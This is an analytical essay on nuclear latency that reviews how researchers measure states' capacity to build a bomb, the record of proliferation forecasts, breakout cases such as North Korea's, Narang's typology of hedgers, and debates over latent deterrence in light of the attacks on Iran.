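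Martinec reports that reprocessing is a relatively noisy indicator, as are power plants and exploring weapons. In this model, "noisy" means that an item fits poorly with the others. The result does not by itself count against Fuhrmann and Tkach, who treat a single reprocessing plant as enough for latency, because a state with a large reprocessing plant can separate plutonium whatever its score on the other 15 items.

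A more serious problem is that the model treats testing a weapon or acquiring an arsenal as evidence of proficiency. A state that chooses not to do these things, such as Japan, therefore tends to get a lower estimate, as if it had failed. Researchers would also have to remove weapons possession from the inputs before using the scores to predict who acquires weapons, because the prediction would otherwise be circular.

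Martinec adds that the model does not explicitly allow for change over time or for links between activities. A country that has tested a bomb has almost certainly pursued one, so the two items partly repeat the same evidence. Treating them as independent probably makes the estimates look more precise than they are.

Millimet and Paloyo (2026), in *On the (Mis)Use of Composite Indices*, prove that no linear index, whatever its weights, can guarantee consistent estimates of all the parameters in a multiple regression. If a study uses an index such as Jo and Gartzke's in place of latency itself, some of its results may therefore stay wrong however much data it has. The direction of the error can depend on how the researcher weighted the index's components.

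### Japan, Iraq and Iran under different rules

The measures disagree about three states at times when there was a serious case for calling each one latent. In 1996, Japan was running enrichment and reprocessing plants. In 1990, Iraq was trying to build a bomb in six months. In 2010, Iran was enriching uranium at Natanz and had recently admitted to a second plant at Fordow.

Jo and Gartzke's codebook gives rules but no country scores, and their data end before 2010. The scores in the first row of the table therefore come from applying their rules by hand. The scores in the other rows come from applying Fuhrmann and Tkach's rules to what each state is known to have had.

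| Measure | Japan, 1996 | Iraq, 1990 | Iran, 2010 | Who ranks first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jo and Gartzke's index | 7 out of 7 | 7 out of 7 | 7 out of 7 | Tie |
| Any enrichment or reprocessing plant operating | Yes | Yes | Yes | Tie |
| Plants larger than a laboratory operating | Enrichment and reprocessing | Doubtful | Enrichment only | Japan |
| Plants started between 1939 and 2012 | Fewer than 10 | Fewer than 10 | 10 or more | Iran |

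Iraq's points for steel and for vehicles and radios are the least certain in the first row, because both industries were small. But the threshold is low enough that Peru met it in 2001. All three states tie with Peru on this index, so it cannot help anyone decide which of them to worry about.

The plant data distinguish Iran, Japan and Iraq, but their order depends on the coding rule. Iran has the most plants in the count, partly because it includes small, closed and relocated ones. Japan ranks first if the analyst compares the kinds of plant running on a useful scale. Iraq's rank depends on whether its electromagnetic plants, which were still far from producing enough material for a bomb, are coded as more than laboratories.

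Smith and Spaniel's items would give Japan credit for its civil industry and Iraq credit for pursuing weapons. The items alone don't determine which state would score higher, because the scores also depend on the weights that the model estimated.

None of these rankings reflects Iraq's crash plan to use the uranium in its research reactor fuel. Iraq had the weakest plants of the three, but it already had much of the material it needed, and the datasets don't record how much material a country holds.

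### What the plant data leave out

The biggest gap is the lack of information on stocks of nuclear material. Under Fuhrmann and Tkach's basic rule, Iran would have lost its latency after the June 2025 bombing unless it had another plant running. But with its surviving uranium enriched to 60 percent and one replacement cascade, it could still have been within weeks of a first significant quantity.

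The dataset also records plant size only in broad classes. About 40 percent of the plants are laboratories, which mostly exist to demonstrate that a technology works. The commercial class has no upper limit. The plant that Goldston and colleagues studied could do 4 million SWU a year, roughly 800 to 1,050 times as much as the 5,060 centrifuges that Iran could run under the 2015 deal. Estimating breakout times requires the annual capacity of each plant, which the dataset does not include.

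Mattiacci, Mehta and Whitlark (2022), in *Atomic Ambiguity*, partly fix this by treating openly declared laboratory plants as a separate kind of latency. The distinction makes sense because a small plant that everyone knows about poses a different problem from a large or secret one. Their measure still uses broad categories instead of quantities.

The data omit weaponization entirely, so Iran's entries would be the same whether or not the AMAD project had ever worked on a warhead. The industrial indexes include metallurgy, explosives and electronics, but being able to make radios doesn't show that a country knows how to detonate a nuclear core. A variable for weapons work would also involve many guesses, because such work is so hard to observe.

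Fuhrmann and Tkach accept that they may have missed secret plants. They expect any missing plants to be recent and to belong to states suspected of military aims, which are the cases that matter most. Journalists and governments eventually expose many secret sites, so the record for older years is probably more complete. A fall in the number of plants near the end of the data could partly be due to plants that nobody had yet discovered.

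Hindsight causes a different problem for studies of how governments respond to another country's latency. The dataset records that a plant began in secret, but not when outsiders discovered it. A researcher who uses the construction date for Natanz may therefore assume that Iran's rivals were reacting to the plant before they knew it existed.

Basic totals depend on definitions. Fuhrmann and Tkach count ten states that have acquired nuclear arsenals, while Mattiacci and colleagues count 13 that have ever had nuclear weapons. The difference is probably Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine, which inherited Soviet weapons without building any. Jones, Mattiacci and Nordstrom, in *How leader's type shapes the effect of nuclear latency on dispute involvement*, define latency as being able to produce fissile material without having weapons. By that definition, a state stops being latent when it gets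 its first bomb, so researchers must date that bomb to measure how long the state was latent. India's latency could have ended in 1974, when it exploded a device, or in 1988, when Jo and Gartzke judge that it had components ready for quick assembly.

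## Whether latency predicts who builds a bomb, and how fast

A latency score could help forecast whether a state will start a weapons programme, whether the programme will produce a bomb, and how long that will take. Latency has been most useful for forecasting whether a state will start a programme, mainly because it rules countries out. It has been poor at predicting which capable states will arm, and worse at predicting how many years they need.

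### Forecasts and what happened

In 1960 Denis Healey, later Britain's defence minister, wrote that no country able to make atomic weapons had yet resisted the temptation. Two years later, Leonard Beaton and John Maddox judged that Canada had been able to build a bomb since 1957 and was opposed to having one. *Predicting Proliferation* (Yusuf 2009) cites both views in a review of forecasts since 1946, which draws on declassified American intelligence estimates and published studies.

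American analysts at first underestimated how fast other countries would build a bomb. In August 1949, five days before the first Soviet test, they still thought mid-1953 was the most probable date for it. Their estimates for China moved back and forth. In 1957 they thought China might start a weapons programme more than a decade later. In 1960 they expected a test between 1962 and 1964, and in 1962 they thought it might come several years after 1963. China tested in October 1964, using highly enriched uranium, which the CIA had not expected it to have before 1966.

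From the late 1950s, forecasters mostly named too many countries as future nuclear powers. In the table, Israel counts as armed from about 1967, India from 1974, South Africa from 1979 and Pakistan from some point in the 1980s.

| Forecast | States named | Armed within the period | Ever armed |
|---|---|---|---|
| US intelligence estimate, 1957 | 3 able to produce weapons within 10 years | 1 (France) | 1 |
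| National Planning Association, 1960 | 12 able to build two to four plutonium weapons in 5 years | 2 (France, China) | 3 |
| Robert McNamara, February 1963 | 8 possible new nuclear powers within 10 years | 2 (China, Israel) | 4 |
| Beaton, 1966 | 8 that could arm between 1975 and 1985 | 1 or 2 (South Africa, perhaps Pakistan) | 2 |
| Beaton, 1966 | 16 more by 1995 | 0 | 0 |
| CIA, 1975 | 10 with the potential and incentives, no date | Not applicable | 2 |

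Several of these forecasts described what states could do, so a state that never built a bomb does not prove them wrong. Sweden may well have been as capable as predicted. The mistake was to predict behaviour from capacity, and Yusuf likewise blames the early pessimism partly on an emphasis on technology over intent.

McNamara, the US defence secretary, avoided part of that mistake by also rating each country's motivation. Among his eight countries, he rated motivation as high in China, moderate to high in Israel and moderate in West Germany. China and Israel armed within the decade, while West Germany and the other five did not. He also rated motivation as moderate to high in Egypt, which was not among the eight and never built a bomb. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that a rough judgement of motive added a good deal to a list of capable states. It helped less over a longer period, since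 India and South Africa, whose motivation McNamara considered low or unclear, both armed later.

President Kennedy made the best-known prediction at a press conference on 21 March 1963. Logan, who is sceptical of such warnings, quotes him as fearing "ten nuclear powers instead of four" by 1970 and fifteen or twenty by 1975. There were six in 1970, counting Israel, and seven in 1975, counting India. Today there are nine, one fewer than Kennedy feared for 1970.

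Kennedy qualified his warning with "unless we are successful". The United States then extended security guarantees, pressed allies not to build nuclear weapons and helped negotiate the NPT. The low count is therefore partly a result of policies that the warnings encouraged. It is hard to say how much, but prevention cannot account for the whole error. The 1957 estimate itself described Canada as the least inclined of its three candidates to arm.

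Yusuf concludes that forecasters named the right countries but got the dates wrong. Their record on countries is weaker than this suggests, because Beaton alone named 24 and none of the lists in the table included North Korea. The better lists were short. A 1966 intelligence estimate judged that only India could cross the threshold in the next several years and named Pakistan, South Africa and Egypt as further off. All but Egypt eventually armed, although India took another eight years.

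India's 1974 test, the Indian and Pakistani tests of 1998 and North Korea's first test in 2006 also led to predictions of a chain reaction, but few neighbours followed. Arms Control Wonk's *Predicting Proliferation* (2009) called the record of proliferation "limited and slow", and its writer admitted sometimes joining in the warnings. Pelopidas (2011), in *The Oracles of Proliferation*, argues that American experts have kept up a biased reading of nuclear history, which narrows the policies governments consider. Levite and Dalton's count supports him. They find that some thirty states explored weapons or a threshold capability between the 1950s and the 1980s, and that most stopped short of a bomb or gave it up.

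### Which states start a programme

Political scientists have tried to improve on expert judgement by comparing all countries over many years. In an early study, published in 2004, Sonali Singh and Christopher Way separated countries that explored the nuclear option from those that pursued weapons and those that acquired them. They counted a country as pursuing weapons once it took an important step, such as a cabinet-level decision or work on technology with no other use. They measured capacity with a single yes-or-no threshold based on steel and electricity. They found that industrial development and external threats both made countries more likely to go nuclear.

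Using their seven-indicator index, Jo and Gartzke found in 2007 that technical capacity and security threats helped explain which countries had weapons programmes. The factors that helped explain which countries had the weapons themselves were security threats, economic capacity and domestic politics.

Miller (2017), in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, used logistic regression to estimate the odds that a country without a weapons programme would start one in the following year. In one of his models, crossing Singh and Way's industrial capacity threshold multiplied those odds by 7.24.

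Even such a strong predictor gives mostly false alarms, because weapons programmes are rare. If a country has a 0.2 percent chance of starting one in a given year, multiplying the odds by 7.24 raises the chance to about 1.4 percent. Over ten years, that comes to 13 percent, so an analyst who predicted a programme in every country above the threshold during that period would be wrong about seven times in eight.

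Miller mainly asked whether nuclear power stations lead to weapons. He compared years between 1954 and 2000 in which countries had power reactors with years in which they had none. The percentages below are his, and the numbers of programmes follow from them.

| Countries with a power reactor | Annual chance without one | Annual chance with one |
|---|---|---|
| In operation | 0.25% (14 programmes) | 0.17% (1 programme) |
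| In operation or under construction | 0.20% (11 programmes) | 0.51% (4 programmes) |

Countries that build reactors are also richer and more industrial, so the second row doesn't by itself show that reactors lead to bombs. When Miller controlled for these differences, the odds of a weapons programme were only 1.4 times as high for countries with reactors, and the difference was far from statistically significant. The unadjusted result also depends heavily on Iran, whose reactor project was dormant when it began its weapons work. Seven of the nine models Miller ran gave lower odds of a weapons programme in countries with nuclear power, and none showed a significant effect either way.

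Miller acknowledges that rare events give his tests limited power. With only 15 programmes, the raw counts in the second row are compatible with anything from slightly lower odds to odds eight times as high. His results are good evidence against the old assumption that nuclear power makes weapons much more likely, but they do not rule out a moderate effect.

He suggests the link is weak because power programmes attract inspectors and intelligence services, and because they depend on foreign suppliers who can cut off fuel. When he wrote, 31 countries had working nuclear power programmes, but only 12 produced fuel rods for the most common type of reactor. A government that wants a bomb may therefore do better without a power programme. In 1983, the CIA found no identifiable weapons programme in Iraq and thought Iraq's chances of a nuclear weapons capability by the 1990s depended on importing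 a large reactor. Iraq instead acquired enrichment technology, largely in secret.

None of this shows that latency is a poor predictor, because a power reactor gives a state little latency without a reprocessing or enrichment plant. Miller chose not to test nuclear capacity in general. He considered such a test nearly tautological, since nobody can build a bomb without nuclear knowledge and facilities.

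### Plants built for the bomb

Enrichment and reprocessing plants are harder to use as evidence, because states often build them in order to get a bomb. In a hypothetical group of 100 countries, ten have leaders who want nuclear weapons. All ten build enrichment plants, and five succeed in building a bomb. Another ten countries build plants to make reactor fuel and never want a weapon. A researcher who knew only which countries had plants and which had bombs would find that a quarter of the countries with plants had bombs, while none of the others did. But the plants did not create the desire for weapons, and giving a plant to an uninterested country would not lead it to build a bomb.

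The real figures look similar. Of the 31 countries in the plant data, 22 had built at least one plant with a military purpose, and ten of those acquired weapons. None of the nine countries with purely civilian plants did. This comparison is partly circular, because coders classify a plant as military if it belonged to a weapons programme.

Researchers often try to deal with reverse causation by measuring capacity a year before the outcome, as Miller did for power reactors. A one-year gap is too short for an enrichment plant, which leaders may have ordered five or ten years earlier. It would be better to date the decision to seek a bomb, but governments usually keep that secret. Power reactors are easier to date, and Miller found that France, North Korea, South Africa, South Korea and Taiwan all began building theirs after starting weapons programmes.

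Latency can still help forecast who will build a bomb despite reverse causation, because a plant that leaders built for a bomb is a good warning that they want one. But reverse causation makes the numbers a bad guide to policy. Many buyers of enrichment plants already wanted the bomb, so the numbers don't measure how many weapons programmes would disappear if suppliers refused to sell the plants.

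### Which programmes finish

Of the 17 countries in Miller's data that pursued weapons after 1954, seven acquired them. Success was about as common with a nuclear power programme (four of nine) as without one (three of eight). Miller put North Korea in the group without nuclear power because its reactors were not connected to power lines. If it were moved to the other group, the success rates would be 50 percent with a programme and 29 percent without one. The difference between the groups is not statistically significant under either classification.

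A country needs some minimum capacity to build a bomb. Beyond that minimum, the reactions of other governments seem to have mattered at least as much as capacity. In the 1970s, Brazil, Iran, Pakistan, South Korea and Taiwan all sought enrichment or reprocessing technology abroad. In all five cases, the United States fully or partly succeeded in blocking the exports or tightening the controls on them. Only Pakistan went on to build a bomb. Kroenig found that foreign help speeds acquisition, and a measure of domestic industry would miss that help too.

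### Thirty predictors and a handful of bombs

A statistical model with many possible explanations and few events can fit the past well by chance. Miller, citing a 2016 article by Mark Bell, writes that quantitative studies have identified more than thirty supposedly significant predictors of proliferation. If researchers tested thirty unrelated variables separately at the usual 5 percent level, they would have a 79 percent chance of finding at least one "significant" result.

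Bell used out-of-sample tests to look for this problem. In these tests, a researcher estimates a model on some of the cases and uses it to predict the rest. A variable should improve those predictions if it reflects a real tendency rather than a lucky fit to the first cases. Few of the published variables did well in these tests. But the tests relied on the same few cases of countries building a bomb, so a variable that failed may have a real effect too small to detect.

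Disagreement over basic facts adds to the uncertainty. Montgomery and Sagan (2009), in *The Perils of Predicting Proliferation*, identify five serious problems with statistical studies of proliferation. They argue that the start and end dates of weapons programmes are ambiguous, and that researchers rarely test whether other dates would change the result. They also say the studies overlook factors such as prestige and bureaucratic power, and often use poor proxies for the factors they include.

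Miller's later study partly answers this complaint by repeating the comparison of success rates with two other lists of weapons programmes. On Philipp Bleek's list, countries without nuclear power succeeded 60 percent of the time and those with it 50 percent, which reverses the order found with his original list. Miller's conclusion that nuclear power gives no clear advantage still holds after this check, but a claim that it helps or hurts by some precise amount would not.

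### Years from plant to bomb

The simplest way to test latency as a measure of speed is to see how long states took to build a bomb once they had the plant or the material. The table covers five states that armed after 1964. Asterisks mark approximate or disputed dates.

| State | First enrichment or reprocessing plant running | Enough material for a bomb | First device or test | Plant to device | Material to device |
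|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Israel | 1965* | 1966* | Device in 1967*, no acknowledged test | About 2 years | About 1 year |
| India | 1964 | Between 1965 and 1972* | Test in 1974 | 10 years | 2 to 9 years |
| South Africa | 1977* | 1979* | Device in 1979*, no known test | About 2 years | Less than a year |
| Pakistan | Between 1978 and 1981* | 1982* if imported, 1985* if home-made | Device in 1987*, test in 1998 | 6 to 9 years | 2 to 5 years |
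| North Korea | 1990* | By 1992* or in 2003 | Test in 2006 | About 16 years | 14 years or 3 years |

States have taken between two and 16 years to get from a plant to a device, so having a plant is a poor guide to when a state will have a bomb. Having the material narrows the range less than one might expect. South Africa was quick because its engineers had built the rest of a device while they waited for the uranium, as the formula for time to a weapon predicts. India was slow largely because its leaders had not yet decided to go ahead. Indira Gandhi approved work on a test only in 1972, and the explosion followed within two years.

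Those intervals therefore reflect both engineering and politics. They also end at different events. If the endpoint were a nuclear test, Pakistan's interval from plant to device would be at least 17 years, ending in 1998, and Israel's would have no end. Some endpoints are little more than informed guesses, because Israel has never confirmed its weapons and Pakistan's leaders had reasons both to exaggerate and to conceal their progress.

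The table also leaves out every state that has not built a bomb. Japan has been able to reprocess fuel since the 1970s and has not built one, while Iraq and Libya tried and failed. An average of the five successes would therefore suggest that a plant leads to a bomb within about a decade, but most states with a plant have never built a bomb. Even a sixth state from the same pool as these five would have a one-in-three chance of falling outside their range.

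Jacques Hymans, a political scientist, found that later weapons programmes took longer, although the science was better known and the equipment easier to buy. Successful programmes that began before 1970 took about seven years on average, and those that began afterwards took about 17. Hymans blames management, arguing that many of the later programmes belonged to governments whose leaders interfered with their scientists and destroyed the professional culture the work needed. The later average rests on only three successes, and those states also faced the NPT and tighter export controls, so it is hard to isolate the effect of management. The pattern is still strong evidence that a state's capacity does not determine how fast it builds a bomb.

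### North Korea's open breakout

North Korea is the closest thing to a direct test of breakout time, because it openly expelled inspectors, left the NPT and used material they had been monitoring. It had secretly begun building a reactor in 1980. American intelligence detected the work in 1982 but did not recognize until 1984 that the reactor was well suited to making plutonium. By 1992, according to Miller, IAEA analysis suggested that North Korea had probably produced enough plutonium for one or two bombs.

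A 1994 agreement with the United States froze North Korea's plutonium programme in exchange for a promise of fuel oil and two power reactors. About 8,000 spent fuel rods stayed in storage at Yongbyon under IAEA seals. They contained an estimated 25 to 30 kg of plutonium, enough for three significant quantities.

The agreement collapsed in late 2002. In October, American officials said that North Korea had admitted to a secret enrichment programme, which it denied. The United States and its partners stopped the oil shipments in November. In December, North Korea broke the seals, disabled the cameras and ordered the inspectors out. They left on 31 December, and ten days later North Korea announced its withdrawal from the treaty.

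North Korea restarted its reactor in February 2003, but the spent fuel rods it already had mattered more at first. It said it finished reprocessing all of them by the end of June. If it started in mid-January and worked at a steady pace, it would have had its first significant quantity of plutonium after about seven weeks. That fits the IAEA's planning estimate of one to three months for plutonium in spent fuel, though nobody could check the dates. In January 2004, North Korea showed a visiting American scientist, Siegfried Hecker, an empty storage pond and a sample it said was plutonium metal.

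The weapon took much longer to appear. North Korea declared on 10 February 2005 that it had manufactured nuclear weapons, 25 months after it announced its withdrawal. It tested its first device on 9 October 2006, 45 months after the withdrawal announcement. The explosion was smaller than one kiloton, although North Korea had reportedly told China to expect four.

A breakout estimate made in December 2002 could therefore have been roughly right about how long North Korea would need to get the material and still have misled anyone who took it as the time to a test. The 45 months also do not reliably show how long the engineering took, because North Korea might have had an untested device before 2003, made from its earlier plutonium, and its talks with five other governments from August 2003 gave it a reason to delay a test. The weak explosion suggests that its engineers had problems too.

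The case also qualifies Lincy and Milhollin's observation that no country has diverted inspected material and raced for a bomb. North Korea took the rods only after sending the inspectors home, but it did so within weeks. It announced most of the steps itself, so fear of detection did not stop it.

Other governments had plenty of warning but did not prevent the test. An attack on Yongbyon risked a war in which North Korean artillery could hit Seoul, and China opposed strong pressure. The UN Security Council did not adopt its main nuclear sanctions until five days after the explosion. Most of those 45 months were also less useful for stopping the test than they seem, because from the summer of 2003 North Korea could have moved the separated plutonium anywhere in the country.

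## Hedging and deterrence without a finished weapon

Iran and Japan both came within reach of a bomb and, as far as anyone knows, went no further. A government may stop there on purpose, a strategy Levite called nuclear hedging in *Never Say Never Again*. He used it to help explain why the dozens of nuclear states predicted in the 1960s never appeared. In his account, a hedger might need anywhere from several weeks to a few years to build weapons.

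Leaders often avoid a formal decision to seek weapons until they know they can succeed, because an early commitment is dangerous and gains them little. Levite concluded that buying time should be the main aim of nonproliferation policy. This makes sense if hedgers are undecided, since each year of delay is another chance for the threat or the government behind a programme to disappear. But he accepted that some hedgers might decide to build under certain circumstances.

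### Why stop at the threshold

A leader who stops at the threshold can satisfy officials who want a bomb without alarming those who don't. Levite and Dalton add that the position is easy to defend legally, because neither the NPT nor the newer treaty prohibiting nuclear weapons forbids a state from having the capability to build them. Taiwanese officials said explicitly early in their programme, in the 1970s and 1980s, that the threshold was their goal.

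A government can also offer nuclear restraint in exchange for concessions. Sweden explored nuclear weapons in the 1950s and obtained American help with civil nuclear power and a tacit promise of protection. Italy drew Washington's attention to a weapons project it shared with France and Germany, and eventually gained a role in NATO's nuclear sharing, under which allies host American bombs.

The political scientist Vipin Narang counted ten states that tried to build a bomb in secret, and only South Africa succeeded, according to *Seeking The Bomb* (Switzer, 2024), a review of Narang's book of the same name.

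Waiting has drawbacks too. Plutonium keeps well, but plants age and engineers lose their skills, so a government has to keep spending to maintain its capability. Its scientists may go further than ministers have authorized. Foreign governments can also misread the programme. They may dismiss it, which gives the hedger a reason to do more, or they may attack because they think a bomb is coming.

### Narang's three kinds of hedger

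Narang sorts hedgers by what holds them back. Shaw (2022), in *Nuclear Proliferation Is Nuclear Strategy*, sets out Narang's questions in order: whether the state faces an acute threat; if so, whether a great power has formally guaranteed its security; and if not, whether its politicians agree that they want a bomb. A state with an acute threat, no guarantee and a domestic consensus stops hedging and starts building.

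| Kind of hedger | Circumstances | Attitude to the bomb, in Narang's words | Case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical | No acute threat | "explicitly not now, but implicitly not never" | Brazil |
| Insurance | Acute threat, with a great power's guarantee | "explicitly not now, but explicitly in the future if X happens" | Japan |
| Hard | Acute threat, no guarantee, no consensus at home | "explicitly not now, but explicitly not never" | Sweden |

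Japan best fits the category of nuclear hedging. In *Japan's Nuclear Hedge*, Samuels and Schoff describe a pattern that has recurred since China's first nuclear test in 1964. The region becomes more dangerous, Tokyo re-examines its nuclear options, and Washington repeats its promise to defend Japan. In 1965, for example, Prime Minister Sato asked for and received an American assurance that covered the use of nuclear weapons against China in a war.

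Brazil and Sweden, which MIT's *A look at how countries go nuclear* gives as examples of a technical hedger and a hard hedger respectively, fit those categories less neatly. Brazil prepared two shafts for nuclear tests before sealing them in 1990, which goes well beyond keeping useful technology available. Sweden's tacit American protection makes it look partly like an insurance hedger.

Switzer objects that a signed guarantee is less important than whether the government believes its protector will honour it. This matters for forecasting because doubt can turn an insurance hedger into a hard hedger while every treaty stays in force. Narang admits that he has no general theory of how a domestic consensus forms, so an analyst using his scheme may not learn whether one exists until the state has started building a weapon.

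### Replacing arsenals with the capacity to rebuild them

In *The Abolition* (1984), the American writer Jonathan Schell proposed that the nuclear powers could also rely on the capacity to build weapons as a deterrent. They would dismantle all their nuclear weapons by agreement but openly keep the ability to rebuild them. Knowing that rivals could soon rearm would deter governments from cheating, an arrangement Schell called weaponless deterrence. He would also have allowed defences against nuclear attack, so that a cheater could not count on a few hidden bombs getting through.

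Michael Mazarr, a defence analyst, made a less drastic proposal in 1995, for "virtual nuclear arsenals". It would ban assembled, ready-to-use weapons but let the nuclear powers keep the parts, stored separately. These states could reassemble their weapons much faster than Schell's disarmed states could manufacture new ones.

Thomas Schelling, an economist and nuclear strategist, made the best-known objection when he argued that every crisis in a world without nuclear weapons would be a nuclear crisis. Suppose two disarmed states quarrel, and neither can be sure that the other has not begun to rearm. A state that starts rearming loses little if the other turns out to be idle, while a state that waits could end up unarmed against an armed enemy. Both therefore start, and each takes the other's precautions as proof of bad intent. Whichever finishes first can threaten its rival or destroy the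 rival's factories before they produce anything. Both governments can foresee this, so they keep rearmament crews on alert in peacetime and choose targets in advance.

Suppose two rival states, Velland and Torland, each need 30 days to build a first bomb and can then make one a day. Velland starts secretly, and Torland notices ten days later and starts at once. Velland will have built ten bombs before Torland finishes its first. If a treaty raises the time to a first bomb to 90 days for both, Velland still gets ten bombs ahead, because its lead depends only on how long Torland takes to notice and respond. But the treaty lengthens the time between discovery and Velland's first bomb from 20 days to 80, which could be used for diplomacy or air strikes.

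Schell's side has a good reply if Torland's factories are scattered or deep underground, because ten bombs could not then stop Torland from rearming, and Velland would gain little from its head start. They can add that leaders in a crisis today might have only minutes to decide whether to launch missiles, and that weeks would be an improvement. But the major nuclear powers also have submarines that would survive a surprise attack, so none of them has to hurry. A virtual arsenal would need to be able to survive one too, but the more a state scatters and hides its factories or warhead parts, the harder they are for inspectors to count.

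India and Pakistan provide a partial test of Schelling's argument. In the 1990s, both were thought to keep the parts of their weapons separate, which Levite and Dalton call "non-weaponized deterrence". When India tested nuclear weapons in May 1998, Pakistan followed within three weeks, but neither attacked the other's nuclear sites. The episode supports Schelling's prediction of a rush much better than his prediction of a pre-emptive attack, although peacetime tests are an easier case than wartime rearmament.

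Any such agreement would also need a reliable measure of latency. According to Shaw, Schelling imagined in a 2009 essay a schedule of how many weapons each government could produce and how soon, with corresponding inspections. Scott Sagan thought that any general measure of latency was "likely to be a chimera". Governments already struggle to agree on how fast Iran could enrich uranium, and they would also have to agree on how fast every former nuclear power could make and assemble warheads.

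### How a state without a bomb might deter or bargain

In *Influence Without Arms* (2024), Matthew Fuhrmann describes three ways latency could deter an attack. The latent state can threaten to build a bomb if anyone attacks it. It can threaten to build one during a long conflict and then use it. Its enemies may also hold back because they cannot be sure it has no bomb already.

The threat to use a bomb later in the conflict works only if the state can build one before the war ends. Iran was an estimated three to six months from a weapon when Israel attacked it in June 2025, and the fighting lasted 12 days. In 2026, the estimate was nine months to a year, and the war reached a truce in less than six weeks. An attacker who expects a short war has little reason to fear a weapon that would take months to build.

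The threat to arm in response to an attack has a different weakness. It works only if the enemy believes that the latent state won't build a bomb if left alone, because an enemy who expects a bomb anyway won't be deterred by the threat of one. Levite and Dalton likewise write that deterrence from the threshold has to come with a credible promise of restraint, and that without one the threat may provoke the attack it was meant to prevent.

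Tristan Volpe, a political scientist, applies similar reasoning to bargaining in *Leveraging Latency* (2023). A state that wants concessions in return for not building a bomb has to convince others that it could build one and that it won't if it gets what it wants. Greater capability strengthens the first claim but weakens the second, so bargaining power is greatest at an intermediate level of capability.

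A toy formula shows the shape of the argument. Let $c$ be capability on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose other governments believe the threat with probability $c$ and the promise with probability $1 - c$. The state's leverage is then

$$L = c\,(1 - c)$$

Leverage is 0.09 when $c$ is 0.1, rises to 0.25 when $c$ is 0.5, and falls back to 0.09 when $c$ is 0.9. Real credibility would not vary this regularly, and the peak could lie elsewhere.

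Iran's record fits this pattern fairly well. In 2013, when its breakout time was two or three months, it obtained an interim deal, followed by relief from sanctions in 2015. In the spring of 2025, when its breakout time was about a week, it negotiated with Washington again, and war followed. But Iran's greater capability may not explain the difference, because the United States had a different government by then and its withdrawal from the first deal had given both sides less reason to trust a second.

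A threshold state can also use its position aggressively. It might support armed groups abroad or carry out small attacks, expecting its enemies to limit their reprisals for fear of provoking it into building a weapon. Levite and Dalton think Iran's case shows that this is possible and perhaps tempting. If they are right, some of the protection that a state gets from latency makes its neighbours less safe.

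### What the conflict data show

To test whether latency protects states, Fuhrmann and Tkach added it to an existing statistical model of conflict between 1945 and 2000. Each observation paired a possible attacker with a possible target in one year, and the outcome was whether the attacker started a militarized dispute against the target. They used their lenient rule, which counts a country as latent if it has a single working plant.

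| Comparison | Change in the chance of a dispute | After allowing for active weapons programmes |
|---|---|---|
| The target is latent | Nearly 40% lower | Still lower, and statistically significant |
| The challenger is latent | 77% higher | No longer statistically significant |

The protective effect is large and is not simply a by-product of weapons programmes. When the model also included those programmes, a target's active pursuit of a bomb had no clear effect on its chance of facing a dispute, but a challenger pursuing a bomb was more likely to start a dispute.

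Fuhrmann and Tkach rightly called their findings preliminary. Most disputes in these data are threats, shows of force or minor clashes, so the findings provide little evidence about the risk that somebody will bomb an enrichment plant. Such attacks are too rare for this kind of model to measure that risk. States with civil enrichment plants also tend to be rich, stable and friendly with powerful countries, and a model can only partly control for these advantages.

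Another problem is that a plant can deter only people who know or suspect that it exists, and 21 of the 31 countries in the plant data built at least one in secret. The data don't record when outsiders found out, so the model counts secret plants as possible deterrents even before anyone outside knew of or suspected them. This could make the estimated effect smaller than the true effect of a known plant. It could also mean that part of the estimated effect comes from something else that latent states have in common.

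Rupal Mehta and Rachel Whitlark reached a more sceptical conclusion in *The Benefits and Burdens of Nuclear Latency* (2017), which gives more weight to the penalties other states can impose. Studies can disagree because they count different plants or examine different outcomes.

The evidence that latency helps states win favours from allies comes largely from individual cases. Sweden, Italy and Japan all gained something, and IRSEM, a French defence research institute, describes Japan's latency as a way to push the United States towards stronger guarantees. The approach also carries risks. In the 1970s, the United States threatened to stop protecting South Korea if it persisted with a weapons programme, and South Korea's leaders backed down. A list of successful bargains leaves out governments that hinted at a bomb and got nothing.

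Latency probably gives a state some protection in ordinary disputes. Ford (2024) accepts this in *Nuclear “Latency” and its Discontents*, despite the sceptical title. The 40 percent figure is too uncertain to measure that protection, and it should not reassure a government whose main enemy is considering an air strike.

### Preventive attack and the lessons of Iran

Israel destroyed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and a Syrian one in 2007 to keep the two countries from using them to make a bomb. Such attacks are rare. Levite and Dalton find that governments facing a threshold state tend to put off a decision, as the United States did over China in the 1950s and 1960s and later over North Korea. An attack may delay a programme by only a few years while convincing the country's leaders that they need a weapon. Iraq's turn to secret enrichment in the 1980s is a common example.

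A short breakout time makes waiting riskier for a rival because it leaves less time to respond. If Velland needs a year to make its material, a rival can wait for good evidence that Velland has decided to build a bomb. If Velland needs a week, the rival has to attack on suspicion or accept that it may act too late. Shortening breakout time can make a threat to build a bomb more believable, but it can also give an enemy a stronger reason to strike first.

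Iran's experience since June 2025 appears to be a clear failure of latent deterrence. Iran was days from having enough material for a bomb, and its officials and lawmakers had threatened for years to leave the NPT, but Israel and the United States still attacked it. They attacked again eight months later, when Iran still had most or all of its uranium. Levite and Dalton think Iran's leaders could reasonably conclude that stopping short of the bomb had left them vulnerable, especially if they compare Iran with North Korea, which built the bomb and has not faced a similar attack.

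Defenders of latent deterrence can answer that it worked for a long time. In 2012, Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu publicly drew a red line at uranium enriched to 20 percent. Iran began enriching to 60 percent in April 2021, and Israel did not launch its bombing campaign for another four years. According to Levite and Dalton, Israel acted only after apparently concluding that Iran was moving beyond the threshold. On this reading, Iran's restraint protected it until Israel stopped believing in that restraint.

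The delay may have had other causes, though. Israel may have doubted that it could destroy the deeply buried plants on its own, and it had to consider the rockets of Hezbollah, Iran's ally in Lebanon. By the time Israel attacked in mid-2025, it had badly weakened Hezbollah. This suggests that Iran's conventional forces and allies had provided much of the deterrence that people credited to its centrifuges.

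The 2026 attack is harder to reconcile with an optimistic view. If Iran's threat to arm in response to an attack had been effective, it should have been most believable after the first war, when Iran had been bombed despite having no weapon and had strong reason to reconsider building one. Instead, the threat probably became less frightening after June 2025, because Iran's enemies had seen that bombing it did not quickly lead to an Iranian bomb, whether Iran was unable or unwilling to build one.

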